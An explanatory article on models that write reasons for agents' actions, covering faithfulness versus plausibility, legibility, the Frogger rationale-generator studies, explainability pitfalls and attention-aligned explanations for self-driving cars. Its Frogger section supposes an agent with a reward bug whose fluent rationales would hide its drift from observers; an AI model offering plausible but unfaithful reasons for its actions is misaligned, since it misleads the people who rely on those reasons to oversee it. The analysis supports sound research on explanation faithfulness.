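# Models that write reasons for an agent's actions, and whether those reasons make its behaviour legible

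## What a generated rationale is, and what can be asked of it

A generated rationale is a sentence or longer passage in which a model gives a reason for something that an agent did or is about to do. The agent may be a video game character, a car, a program that negotiates or a language model doing a task. Since about 2017, researchers have trained neural networks to write such reasons, at first to help people who work beside an agent understand it, and later also to help people supervise it. Researchers ask whether a rationale gives the actual cause of the behaviour or is only a plausible story, and whether a person who reads it can tell what the agent will do next.

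Suppose that a delivery robot in a hospital comes to a junction on its way to the pharmacy. The right-hand corridor is shorter, but the robot turns left. Its designers experiment and find the cause: in training, the network that steers the robot came to avoid floors that reflect the ceiling lights, and a cleaner has just polished the floor on the right. Some visitors also happen to be standing there, but the robot would have turned left without them. Here are three sentences that a model might print on the robot's screen:

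- "The robot turned left because the floor on the right was shiny."
- "The robot turned left because the corridor on the right was crowded."
- "The robot turned left because left had the higher score."

The sentence about the floor is true and the one about the crowd is false, though most nurses would more readily believe the one about the crowd. The sentence about the score is also true, since the network scores each direction and the robot takes the one with the highest score, but it is equally true of every other turn the robot makes.

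Plausibility is how convincing a rationale seems to a human reader, and the rationale about the crowd is the most plausible of the three. Faithfulness is how accurately a rationale reports what caused the action, and the rationale about the floor is more faithful than the one about the crowd. Legibility is how well an observer can infer an agent's goal and anticipate its behaviour. A nurse who has read the rationale about the floor can expect the robot to avoid the next polished corridor, whereas one who has read about the crowd will wrongly expect it to go down that corridor if it is empty. The rationale about the score does not help her predict what the robot will do. Reasoning–action consistency is agreement between the move that a rationale names and the move that follows or has taken place. All three rationales are consistent in this sense because they all name a left turn.

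### From a situation to a sentence

An agent's policy is the rule or network that turns what it observes into an action. The state is the situation at one moment, which for the robot is its position and camera picture, and the action is one of the moves available to it. In Q-learning, a common training method, the agent estimates how much future reward it will collect if it takes each action in a given state. These estimates are called Q-values, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest one. Such a policy contains no words, so a sentence about the robot's turn has to come from some other mechanism, or from a network that handles both words and actions.

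For the earliest systems that mechanism came from machine translation. A sequence-to-sequence model reads one sequence of symbols and writes another. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, built one from two recurrent networks, which go through a sequence one item at a time and carry a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The encoder takes in the source sentence word by word, and its final hidden state *v* stands for the whole sentence. The decoder starts from *v* and at each step gives every word in its vocabulary a probability. The probability of a complete output is the product of these steps:

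$$p(y_1,\ldots,y_{T'} \mid x_1,\ldots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T'} p(y_t \mid v, y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1})$$

Each output word *y* therefore depends on the source words *x* and on the words already written. The sentence is complete when the decoder outputs a special end symbol.

Training needs paired examples. Sutskever and colleagues used 12 million English sentences with their French translations, and adjusted the network's weights to raise the average log probability of the correct translation given its source. They produced new translations with beam search, which keeps a small number of probable partial sentences, extends each with every possible word, and discards all but the most probable results.

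One vector is a narrow channel for a long sentence. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a vector $h_j$ for each source word and gave the decoder a fresh mixture of them for each output word:

$$c_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}h_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}$$

Here $e_{ij}$ is a score for how well source position *j* fits the output word at position *i*. A small network, trained together with the rest of the model, computes it. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to one, and researchers call this weighting attention. When the model translated "European Economic Area", the weight for the French word "zone" fell on "Area", at the other end of the phrase. Because anyone can plot such weights, many researchers came to treat them as explanations, but later work cast doubt on that reading.

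The same procedure can train a network to write reasons if the source is an encoded record of a state and an action, rather than a sentence in another language, and the target is the reason a person gave. But the training objective is still to raise the probability of the words people supplied. If people who watched the robot wrote about crowds, the network will learn to write about crowds, even if the steering network responded to something else.

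### Scores for generated sentences

The usual way of scoring the output also comes from translation. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) scores a translation by its closeness to human reference translations. For runs of one, two, three and four words, it calculates the fraction of the candidate's runs that also occur in a reference, counting each run at most as often as it appears in any single reference. If the reference is "The cat is on the mat", a candidate of "the" repeated seven times gets two sevenths for single words. The final score, between 0 and 1, is the geometric mean of the four fractions, multiplied by a penalty if the output is too short. Papineni and colleagues meant it for averages over a whole test set, and warned that scores on single sentences often differ from human judgment.

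CIDEr (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014), a metric designed for image captions, also compares runs of one to four words, but gives more weight to those that are rare across the dataset. It turns each sentence into a vector of these weights and averages the cosine similarity between the candidate and the references. With 48 references per image, CIDEr chose the same caption from a pair as human judges did 84 percent of the time. A common variant, CIDEr-D, multiplies the result by ten, so a score of 1 does not mean a perfect match.

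Suppose an annotator watched the robot and wrote the sentence about the crowd as the reference. The sentence about the floor gives a different cause, but it shares ten of its twelve words and eight of its eleven word pairs with the reference. It loses points only for the words that make it true. CIDEr would make the loss larger, because it gives rarer words more weight, and "shiny" and "crowded" are rarer than "the robot turned left". Both measures compare a sentence with what a person wrote, and neither takes the policy as an input.

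### Intention, and motion that gives a goal away

Many rationales give a purpose as well as a cause, for example that the robot turned left "to get to the pharmacy". The purpose is a stated intention, which implies more than a stated cause does. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that an intention is more than a combination of beliefs and desires. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) summarises his view that intentions are partial plans that an agent is committed to carrying out. A woman who intends to catch a train has to work out how to reach the station, turn down an invitation that would make her miss the train, and look for another route if the road is closed. Someone who merely wishes to be on the train need not do any of this.

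Cohen and Levesque (1990) put the idea into formal logic in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*. In their theory, an intention combines a chosen goal with a commitment to it. They define the commitment by the conditions under which the agent may drop the goal. A fanatically committed agent keeps its goal until it believes it has achieved the goal or never can. An agent with a weaker, relativised commitment may also drop the goal when the reason for adopting it no longer holds.

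On this account, a stated intention has consequences that an observer can check. If the robot intends to reach the pharmacy, it should try a third route when somebody blocks the left corridor too. A network that maps each camera image to a steering angle may move as if it had a destination, even though it contains nothing that works as a plan. Some researchers use a weaker definition of intention. In *The Mirror Agent Model*, Persiani and Hellström (2022) equate the intention of their Q-learning agent with its policy, which makes intention easy to compute but leaves out commitment.

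When people watch an agent, they infer a goal whether or not the agent has one, and roboticists have studied how movement can help observers infer the correct goal. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. The two can conflict. When a robot arm reaches for one of two neighbouring cups, a straight path is predictable, but for much of the way an observer cannot tell which cup the arm will take. If the arm is reaching for the left cup, a path that swings out to the left is less efficient but shows the goal almost at once.

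The measure is still in use. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) adopts it in this form:

$$\text{legibility}=\frac{\int P(G^*\mid \xi_{S\to x_t})\,(T-t)\,dt}{\int (T-t)\,dt}$$

$G^*$ is the true goal, $\xi_{S\to x_t}$ the path from the start to the position at time *t*, and *T* the total duration. The score is the average probability that an observer would give to the true goal, with early moments counting most. In the model of the observer, the probability of each possible goal falls exponentially with the length of the detour, which is the path so far plus the shortest route from there to the goal, minus the direct route from the start. Suppose both cups are 10 units from the start, and the hand has travelled 5 units and has 5.2 left to the left cup and 7 to the right. The detours are 0.2 and 2 units. Since $e^{-0.2}$ is about 0.82 and $e^{-2}$ about 0.14,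 an observer with no prior preference would give the left cup a probability of about 86 percent.

Such clarity can make an agent worse at its task. Persiani and Hellström trained agents to cross tunnels while walking on tiles of a given colour, and then rewarded actions that distinguished the agent's policy from the alternatives. As they raised the weight on this reward from zero to its highest setting, measured legibility rose from 0.30 to 0.51, but the chance of getting through a tunnel without hitting an obstacle fell from 99 to 87 percent. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) applies the idea to robots that assist with a person's goal, where the robot's motion has to show which goal it has inferred and how confident it is.

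Words can also help an observer infer an agent's goal. In a user study, Persiani and Hellström had a robot announce parts of its plan, starting with the actions most informative to an observer. Participants guessed the goal much sooner than when the robot announced its actions in order or in reverse. On average, the most informative actions were those that directly achieved the goal.

### Convincing and accurate explanations

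An observer can guess the goal correctly and still not know how the agent arrived at its action. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers working on language models to make a similar distinction. They define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They give the example of a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations, which produces plausible text with no guarantee of faithfulness. They also ask the reader to imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they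 went further and called the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that two popular kinds of evidence, human ratings and users' success at a task, cannot establish that an explanation is faithful. They reason that raters able to see whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. For task success, they describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. A rationale can therefore help people even if it is false. Any improvement in how well readers predict an agent, which researchers call simulatability, has to be measured separately.

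A more direct approach is an intervention test, in which researchers change something and see what else changes. In one version, called erasure, they delete the parts of the input that an explanation marks as important and check whether the model's decision changes. For the hospital robot, somebody could lay a dull carpet over the polished floor and, on a separate run, ask the visitors to leave. If the robot turns right when the carpet is down but still turns left when the visitors are gone, the sentence about the floor passes the test and the sentence about the crowd fails.

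Passing a faithfulness test is evidence only about the situations tested. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation method to be faithful everywhere, because explanations lose information by simplifying. They call for measuring how faithful a method is on particular tasks and kinds of input. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

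### People as a source of reasons

If the training data consist of reasons that people gave, it matters how accurate those reasons are. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) and were pessimistic. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had played a part when asked directly.

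They also discuss an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. People were asked to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. When people got stuck, Maier brushed against a cord as if by accident and set it swinging. Most of them soon tied a weight to one cord and swung it like a pendulum. When asked how they had thought of this, fewer than a third mentioned the cord Maier had set swinging.

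Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their own behaviour often draw on shared beliefs about what usually causes what. They found that people who had only heard a situation described tended to cite the same causes as those who had been in it. If that is right, many sincere human explanations are plausible stories of the kind Jacovi and Goldberg warn about.

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave the main reply in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argued that a report's accuracy depends on how the researcher obtains it. People who think aloud during a task, or report immediately after a short one, can describe what they are attending to or have just attended to, and these reports are often accurate. When people are asked for causes, or asked after a long delay, they are more likely to infer an answer. The shoppers had probably never attended to position, so they had no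 memory of its influence to report. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, so the disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest.

The reply is a reason to collect training data from remarks that people make while they act, as was done for the Frogger agent, rather than from explanations they compose later. The other difficulty remains even when people report their reasons accurately. A nurse who steers a trolley round visitors may correctly say that she did so because of the crowd, but a model that learns from her words will still give the wrong reason for the robot's action.

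### How words can be connected to an action

What a rationale can report about an agent depends on the path between the words and the action. Existing systems use several:

- A separate model writes the sentence afterwards, from a record of the state and the action. This is a post hoc rationale, so it cannot have influenced the move. If two robots turn left at the same junction for different causes, the model has the same input for both and no means of telling them apart.
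- A model writes the sentence afterwards but also receives something from inside the policy, such as the parts of the camera picture that weighed most in the steering. It could now distinguish the two robots. Training may still leave it leaning on the picture alone, if that is enough to reproduce what annotators wrote.
- The agent's own network writes the reason first, and the action then depends on the text as well as on the state. Here the words can be a cause of the action. An experimenter can test whether they are by altering the text and checking whether the robot turns the other way.
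- A program derives the sentence from an explicit plan or goal that also selects the action. Faithfulness then turns on whether the plan really controls the agent, and on whether the sentence renders it correctly.
- A model decodes the sentence from activations, the vectors of numbers that represent a network's internal state at one layer and position. The sentence might then report a cause that appears neither in the state as people see it nor in anything the agent has written, such as a response to reflected light. A decoder can also fill in a likely story from the context, and its output needs the same carpet test as any other rationale.

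## Reasons learned from human players: the Frogger agent

In the arcade game *Frogger*, the player guides a frog up the screen, across a road full of cars and then over a river, where it has to jump from log to log. An agent can learn the game by reinforcement learning, trying out moves and adjusting its policy according to the rewards that follow. Such an agent can play well, but it cannot explain its moves in words. Its Q-values are open to inspection, but they mean little to someone unfamiliar with Q-learning.

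Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, set out to explain each of the agent's moves in everyday English. They treated the task as translation from a record of the move into a sentence. A separate network writes the sentence after the agent has moved, so the rationale is post hoc. The researchers chose Frogger partly because a reinforcement learning agent does not learn to play it as people do, and because the intended readers would not know why such an agent makes its decisions. Yet they trained the network on sentences that came from people.

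### From twelve players to a grammar

The researchers recruited 12 people on three continents to play the game and say aloud what they were thinking. Each player then uploaded a recording to a transcription service and matched the remarks to particular moves. This produced 225 actions, each paired with an explanation.

That is a small set for training a network. Free remarks also make testing difficult, because a generated sentence can be right without resembling what a player said. The researchers therefore used the remarks to write a grammar, a set of rules that produce sentences like the players'. Each rule applies in a certain kind of situation. A hypothetical rule might apply whenever the frog moves up into an empty lane, and produce variants of "The way was clear, so I went forward."

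The rule that applies depends on a triple, $(s_1, a, s_2)$, made up of the state before the move, the move and the state after it. Each state consists of the frog's coordinates and the layout of the grid, and the move is one of the four directions or standing still. The researchers ran the grammar on every possible triple, sorted the results by rule and set aside a fifth of each group for testing. They copied the remaining examples until every rule had 1,000. They then replaced 30 percent of the map's rows in both states with a dummy value to keep the network from memorising the examples.

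They used these pairs to train a sequence-to-sequence model with attention. It had two layers of long short-term memory (LSTM) units, whose gates control how much of the earlier sequence the network keeps from one step to the next. Training went through the data 50 times.

The researchers could have built the same training set before any agent had learned to play, because the triples came from the rules of the game and the sentences came from the grammar. The network learned which remark fits which move, but it had no way to learn why a trained agent chooses one move over another.

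### Scoring the sentences

A network that writes word by word can produce sentences that the grammar does not contain, so the researchers needed a way to decide which rule a generated sentence belonged to. They compared each generated sentence $\hat{y}$ with every sentence $g$ in the set $G$ that the grammar can produce, using BLEU as the measure of similarity, and took the closest one:

$$\hat{g}=\arg\max_{g\in G}\ \mathrm{BLEU}(\hat{y},g)$$

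A generated sentence counted as correct if $\hat{g}$ came from the same rule as the test example. When several rules tied for the highest score, only one of them had to match. The researchers discarded any sentence whose best BLEU score was below 0.7, so that a garbled sentence would not be counted as correct by accident.

They used three maps, on which cars filled 25, 50 or 75 percent of the road and logs filled the same share of the river. One baseline picked a random sentence from the grammar. The other, majority vote, always picked a sentence from the rule that was most common on that map.

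| Obstacles on the map | Network | Majority vote | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.777 | 0.168 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.687 | 0.204 | 0.00 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.178 | 0.00 |

The network beat both baselines by a statistically significant margin on every map. The task was not trivial, since the majority-vote baseline, which always chooses the most common rule, was right at most about a fifth of the time.

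The discarded sentences make the network's own figures harder to interpret. Ehsan and colleagues do not say how many there were, and the accuracy appears to be a share of the sentences that remained. Suppose that the network wrote 1,000 sentences, that 200 fell below the cutoff, and that 640 of the other 800 matched. The reported accuracy would be 0.80, but only 64 percent of all the sentences the network wrote would have been kept and matched. However, the cutoff removes even apt sentences if their wording is unlike the grammar's, so some of the discarded ones may have been good.

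Accuracy here means agreement with a rule that the researchers derived from players' remarks, so even a score of 1.0 would mean only that the network had reproduced the grammar perfectly.

### Which robot people found satisfying

In a second experiment, 53 adults ranked three robots by how satisfying they found the way each one expressed itself. The participants imagined being confined to a protective dome and depending on robots for food. They then watched videos of the robots crossing dangerous ground in a version of Frogger with new graphics. All three robots moved identically. Robot A displayed rationales from the network, such as that it was among boulders and had to wait patiently for a gap. Robot B announced its actions without a reason, as in "I will move right". Robot C displayed only the numerical values of its possible actions. Three of the six videos showed success and three showed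 failure.

Robot A received the most first places, Robot B the most second places and Robot C the most third places. All three pairwise differences were significant. A few people preferred Robot B because it was simple, and one of them complained that Robot A talked too much.

Some participants seem to have taken Robot A's sentences as its actual reasons. One wrote that it showed "what it's doing and why", and another that its sentences made it possible to get into its mind. Participants had no way to check this, and none of the robots gave fluent but deliberately false reasons. The ranking therefore shows that most people preferred sentences with reasons to bare announcements and numbers, but not whether they would have liked false reasons just as much. Ehsan and colleagues proposed a follow-up that would have come closer to answering this, by adding more and more errors to the rationales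 and observing when people's confidence began to fall.

### A larger collection of remarks and two fields of view

In *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues dropped the grammar and trained a network directly on what players said. They built a version of Frogger that paused for ten seconds after every move and switched on the player's microphone. The player explained the move, and software transcribed the explanation. Players could correct the text immediately, and again after the game while they watched a replay. If they repeated a move for the same reason, they could press a button to reuse the previous explanation. Sixty people supplied more than 2,000 explanations in sessions of about 36 minutes.

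On Ericsson and Simon's account, the short delay favours accurate reports, but the direct request for a reason does not.

The researchers chose gated recurrent units (GRUs), which do a similar job to LSTM units, for the new network because the dataset was small. The network's input was a string of symbols, one for each object on the board, followed by the frog's position, the latest action and the number of lives left. *Learning to Generate Natural Language Rationales for Game Playing Agents*, a workshop paper on the same system by Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, gives the input a fixed length of 261 symbols and the output a vocabulary of 1,104. The 2017 paper lists the next state as a separate part of the input, but neither of these later accounts does.

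The agent itself used tabular Q-learning. The researchers had found that it learned to play effectively when it received only a 7 × 7 window of squares around the frog, so they built one generator that received the same window (the focused view) and another that received the whole board (the complete view). When training the complete-view generator, they also replaced each square with a dummy value with a probability of 20 percent, to discourage the network from learning chance correlations. The two generators therefore differed in training noise as well as field of view.

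The two versions could give quite different reasons for the same action. For a move to the right, the window version wrote that there were cars to the left and in front, so the frog "needed to move to the right to avoid them". The whole-board version wrote "I moved right to be more centered", and added that this would leave more time to react to a car from either side. The first reason is about escaping danger and the second is about taking a good position, so only a reader of the second might expect the frog to move sideways on an empty road.

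### How people judged the new sentences

The researchers first checked whether the sentences were plausible. They split 128 participants into two equal groups, one for each generator, and showed them five videos of a single move each. Each move came with three rationales in randomly assigned guises. One was from the network, one was drawn at random from the players' remarks, and one was unanimously chosen from those remarks by three researchers as the best for that move. Participants rated on a five-point scale how far each rationale gave them confidence in the character's ability, looked human, justified the action, and helped them understand why the agent had behaved as it did.

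Both generators did better than the random remarks on all four qualities, by an estimated 1.9 points overall, but worse than the chosen human remarks. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that random remarks are a low baseline. A random remark can be about logs when the frog is on the road, so beating it shows mainly that the generated sentences were about the right situation.

Commenting on the fourth quality, understanding, some participants said they judged a rationale by whether they would have given the same reason themselves, and the more they could relate to it, the higher they rated it. They were judging how plausible the rationale was, even though the statement they were rating was about why the agent had acted.

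The comparison between the two groups favoured the whole-board version, but each participant had rated only one of the generators, and Ehsan and colleagues warned in their workshop paper that such a comparison could not prove any claim about the difference. In a second study, 65 new participants therefore saw both rationales for each move and said which style they preferred in three respects.

| Question | Whole board | Window |
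|---|---|---|
| Which gives more confidence in the agent's ability? | 48 | 15 |
| Which would you prefer from a robot that had made a mistake? | 46 | 17 |
| Which would you prefer from a robot that had done something unexpected? | 45 | 18 |

Each row adds up to 63, so the tallies leave out two participants. All three preferences were statistically significant. People who did not know how the generators worked also described the difference much as the designers had intended. They found the window version concise and short-sighted, and the whole-board version detailed and strategic.

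One participant had more confidence in the whole-board agent because it "thinks about future steps". Another thought that knowing the agent's plans in advance would let people catch its mistakes early, and a third expected to find the faulty step in its reasoning and repair it. These are reasonable expectations of an explanation that reports how an agent makes its decisions. The study did not test them, because participants did not have to predict a move or repair anything.

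### What the generator knew and the agent did not

The whole-board rationales can mention cars and logs outside the agent's window. Reviewing both systems in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, Ehsan and Riedl (2020) write that the window version accurately reflects what the agent is considering, and that they expected the whole-board version to use information that the algorithm does not consider. If an agent with a 7 × 7 window moves right, and the rationale gives a truck eight columns away as the reason, the rationale is false even if it sounds sensible. People still preferred the whole-board version, by three to one on the question of confidence, although it can make this kind of mistake.

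The window version avoids it, but access to the same squares is a weak guarantee. The agent's choice may depend on only three of the window's 49 squares, and the generator has no information about which three.

Another difference in the 2017 system was that the agent had to choose its move from $s_1$, whereas the generator also received the later state, $s_2$. If the frog steps to the right and a car then rolls into the square it has just left, the generator can write that the frog moved to avoid the car, even if the car played no part in the choice. When the cars move regularly, an experienced agent's Q-values already reflect where they will be next, so $s_2$ adds little. When they move unpredictably, the generator explains the choice using information the agent did not have. It is not entirely clear exactly what the 2017 input contained, because Ehsan and Riedl describe that system as having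 used the 7 × 7 window, while the original paper describes the layout of the grid and mentions no window.

The moves that people judged in 2019 came from human players. Ehsan and colleagues passed these moves to the generators, and the preference study used the same set of rationales, so neither study asked anyone to judge an explanation of something the Q-learning agent had done. This makes the two views harder to compare, because a human player sees the whole screen. The whole-board sentence might even be closer to the truth for a human move, but if the Q-learning agent made the same move, the sentence would describe objects that never entered its calculation. Participants would give the same ratings in both cases, since they saw only the move and the words.

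### One move, two motives

The most serious limitation would remain even if the researchers corrected everything mentioned so far. Two hypothetical agents, A and B, learn Frogger. Both gain a reward for reaching the far bank and lose points when a car hits them, but because of a programming mistake, Agent B also gains a little for every step it spends near the right-hand edge. At some moment, each agent has a car directly in front of it and another on its left. The table gives invented Q-values for that moment and for the same position on an empty road.

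| | Up | Left | Right | Move chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, cars present | −10 | −10 | 4 | right |
| Agent B, cars present | −10 | −10 | 8 | right |
| Agent A, empty road | 6 | 3 | 4 | up |
| Agent B, empty road | 6 | 3 | 8 | right |

Agent A moves right because of the cars, and without them it would go up. Agent B would move right in either case. When the cars are present, however, the record of the move is the same for both agents. If $m$ stands for the agent's motive and $y$ for the rationale, then

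$$p(y\mid s_1,a,s_2,m)=p(y\mid s_1,a,s_2)$$

because the network has no input for $m$. It assigns the same probability to every possible sentence in both cases, and if it always writes the most probable one, it writes the same sentence twice. A sentence about avoiding the cars would be faithful for Agent A and unfaithful for Agent B. More remarks from players would not help, and nor would a larger network, since nothing in the input separates the two agents.

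Giving the generator the current Q-values would not be enough either. In the first two rows of the table, both agents rate moving right far above the other moves, but the values of 4 and 8 do not show why. The difference in motive appears only in an intervention test, when somebody removes the cars.

An attentive viewer might notice over a whole game that Agent B keeps drifting to the right. The rationales could make this harder to notice, because the generator would give a new, sensible reason for each step. It might mention a car the first time, the advantage of a central position the second and an approaching log the third.

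A remark borrowed from a human player will often be correct in Frogger, because the game is simple and the cars constrain a trained agent in much the same way as they constrain a person. When an agent that plays well avoids cars, it is usually responding to the cars themselves. The workshop paper makes a related point when it recommends Frogger as a first test because the reasons for each action are easy to separate. But borrowed remarks are least likely to be right when the agent does something a person would not have done, which is also when people most want an explanation. Ehsan and colleagues themselves give failures and unexpected behaviour as the main occasions for explaining.

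The same design appears in work on sentences about people, where the ambiguity is easier to see. Rashkin, Sap and colleagues (2018), in *Event2Mind*, collected about 25,000 short descriptions of events and asked three annotators to supply up to three intents for each. For "PersonX drops a hint", the intents include avoiding rudeness and letting the other person think for themselves. They treat these answers as a distribution over several correct labels and trained encoder-decoder networks to generate likely ones. In their best result on new events, an annotator's intent was among the network's ten most probable outputs 43 percent of the time. This is a sound way to model what people commonly infer, but it cannot determine what a particular person intended. Guo, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence-Aware Inferential Text Generation with Vector Quantised Variational AutoEncoder*, use the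 example of someone who reads another person's diary. The person may be looking for secrets, or the owner may have invited them to read it, and the description alone is not enough to tell which. Their system searches a collection of story books for passages that could supply the missing background. This improves the match with annotators' answers, but a passage from a novel gives only a possible background, which may have nothing to do with the actual one.

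Frogger players' remarks have the same property. On the same board, one player may step right to dodge a car and another to get closer to the middle. A network that learns from both will tend to write whichever reason is more common among players in similar positions.

### The purpose of the rationales, and misplaced trust

In 2017, Ehsan and colleagues wrote that rationalizations need not accurately reflect an agent's true decision-making process, although they must give some insight into what the agent is doing. They argued from human conversation, where people accept a stated reason as some insight into the speaker's mind even when the speaker has made it up on the spot. A machine that talks this way, they argued, would be easy for non-experts to understand, might build rapport, and could respond fast enough to work alongside a person in real time. The researchers expected other techniques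 to supplement rationalizations when a user needs a deeper or more accurate explanation.

The comparison with people has a weak point. When a colleague gives a doubtful reason for what she did, the listener still knows a great deal about her, because they have similar needs, fears and habits. She may also feel bound by the reason and act on it next time. The agent's table of Q-values has no such resemblance to the listener, and displaying a rationale doesn't change any number in it. The rationale can reliably describe the situation, for example that there is a car on the left, but its claim about why the agent acted has much less support.

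By 2019 Ehsan and colleagues had replaced the term "rationalization" with "rationale generation". They wanted to signal that agency lies with the person who interprets the sentence, not with the agent that produces it, and to avoid the suggestion of making excuses for a controversial action. The definition hardly changed. A rationale was an explanation that justifies an action based on how a human would think, and it did not necessarily reveal the agent's true decision process.

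In a later review of the two systems, Ehsan and Riedl, from the same group, were more cautious about the effects on users. They asked whether explanations should always encourage people to accept what a machine has done. Their example is a hospital system that decides the order in which radiologists look at cases. Since its recommendations will sometimes be wrong, they suggest that it might be better for an explanation to prompt reasonable scepticism.

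The following year, Ehsan and Riedl (2021), in *Explainability Pitfalls*, introduced the term "explainability pitfall" for a negative effect of an explanation that no one intended or anticipated, such as misplaced trust or an inflated idea of what a system can do. Pitfalls differ from dark patterns, which are designed to trick users, although a dishonest designer could turn a pitfall into a dark pattern.

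Their evidence came from another experiment with three robots, which crossed a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to bring food to stranded explorers. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) reports the study at greater length (XAI is short for explainable AI). As in 2017, one robot displayed generated rationales, one announced its actions and one displayed its Q-values. All three followed the same sequence of moves, which this time came from a trained Q-learning agent. The researchers compared participants with and without a background in AI. They told neither group that the numbers were Q-values or which number belonged to which action.

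Both groups put unwarranted faith in the numbers. People with an AI background associated them with logical, algorithmic thinking. They thought the robot they understood least was more intelligent, and many expected to use the numbers later to diagnose faults or predict behaviour, even though they could not make sense of them at the time. People without an AI background took their own inability to understand the numbers as a sign of the robot's intelligence. Ehsan and colleagues found that the group with more knowledge of AI was more prone to over-trust numbers.

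Of the three displays, the Q-values were the most closely connected to the policy, yet they gave people a mistaken idea of how much they had learned. Ehsan and Riedl point out that a Q-value contains no information about why one action is better than another. So an explanation can create misplaced trust even when every figure in it is correct.

Ehsan and Riedl apply the term "pitfall" to the numbers, but the 2019 preference study also seems to fit their definition. Its participants watched the same moves with two sets of captions, and 48 of them had more confidence in the agent's ability when they read the whole-board captions. The agent's ability was the same in both cases, so their confidence rose because of the wording. The strategic foresight they admired came from the remarks of human players.

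To reduce such effects, Ehsan and Riedl recommend more studies of how different groups interpret explanations, and training for both designers and users. They also propose explanations that make people stop and think, for instance by asking what the system would do if the situation were different. A user could ask what each of the two imaginary agents would do if the cars were gone. Agent A would move the frog up, and Agent B would move it right. A program could find these answers by running each agent's policy on the altered board, which the Frogger rationale generators never do.

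## Driving explanations tied to the controller's attention

*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) describes a controller network that takes in dashcam video and predicts how the car should move. A second network writes what the car is doing and why, for example that it is slowing down because the light is red. Unlike the Frogger generators, which received nothing from inside the agent whose moves they explained, this second network can use a record of which parts of the picture the controller weighted most.

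Kim and colleagues distinguished rationalizations, which justify a system's behaviour after the event, from introspective explanations, which draw on the system's internal state and are meant to represent how its input caused its behaviour. They thought that rationalizations could help people accept self-driving cars, but would be less useful for understanding what causes a car's behaviour or for communicating with it.

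### A controller that weights parts of the picture

The controller is the policy in this system. At each moment *t* it takes the four latest video frames. A convolutional network, which passes small filters over an image, divides the view into a grid of 240 regions and describes each region *i* by a vector of 64 numbers, $x_{t,i}$. The controller then gives each region a weight, $\alpha^c_{t,i}$. Together the weights form the attention map. As in the translation models, they add up to one and determine how much each item, here a region of the picture, contributes to a sum:

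$$y^c_t=\sum_i \alpha^c_{t,i}\,x_{t,i}$$

An LSTM network takes this sum and predicts the car's acceleration and change of course. Kim and colleagues trained it to reproduce what the human driver in each video had done. They could also add a penalty that concentrated the map on fewer regions. Raising the strength of this penalty, $\lambda_c$, from 0 to 100 made the maps sparser but increased the average error in acceleration from 2.29 to 2.68 metres per second squared.

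### Three ways to connect the sentence

The text generator is another LSTM, which writes one word at a time about a stretch of video. In every version it receives the controller's predicted acceleration and course. The versions differ in how the generator weights the regions of the picture:

- With strongly aligned attention, the generator has no map of its own and uses the controller's weighted sums, $y^c_t$.
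- With weakly aligned attention, the generator calculates its own map, $\alpha^j$, and training penalises it for differing from the controller's map.
- In the rationalization version, the generator calculates its own map and there is no penalty.

The penalty in the weakly aligned version is

$$\mathcal{L}_a=\lambda_a\sum_t\sum_i \alpha^c_{t,i}\left(\log\alpha^c_{t,i}-\log\alpha^j_{t,i}\right)$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two maps are identical and positive otherwise. The outer sum adds these divergences over the moments in the video. The constant $\lambda_a$, which Kim and colleagues set to 10, sets the penalty's weight relative to the other training goals.

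Here is an invented example with one frame and only three regions.

| Region | Controller | Generator early in training | Generator later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Side road on the right | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Trees | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Early in training the divergence is 0.7 × log(0.7/0.1) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.8) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.1). With natural logarithms this is 1.36 − 0.28 + 0, or about 1.08, so the penalty is 10.8. Later the divergence is about 0.03 and the penalty about 0.3. Each term is multiplied by the controller's weight, so most of the penalty comes from regions that the controller weights heavily and the generator weights lightly, such as the vehicle ahead.

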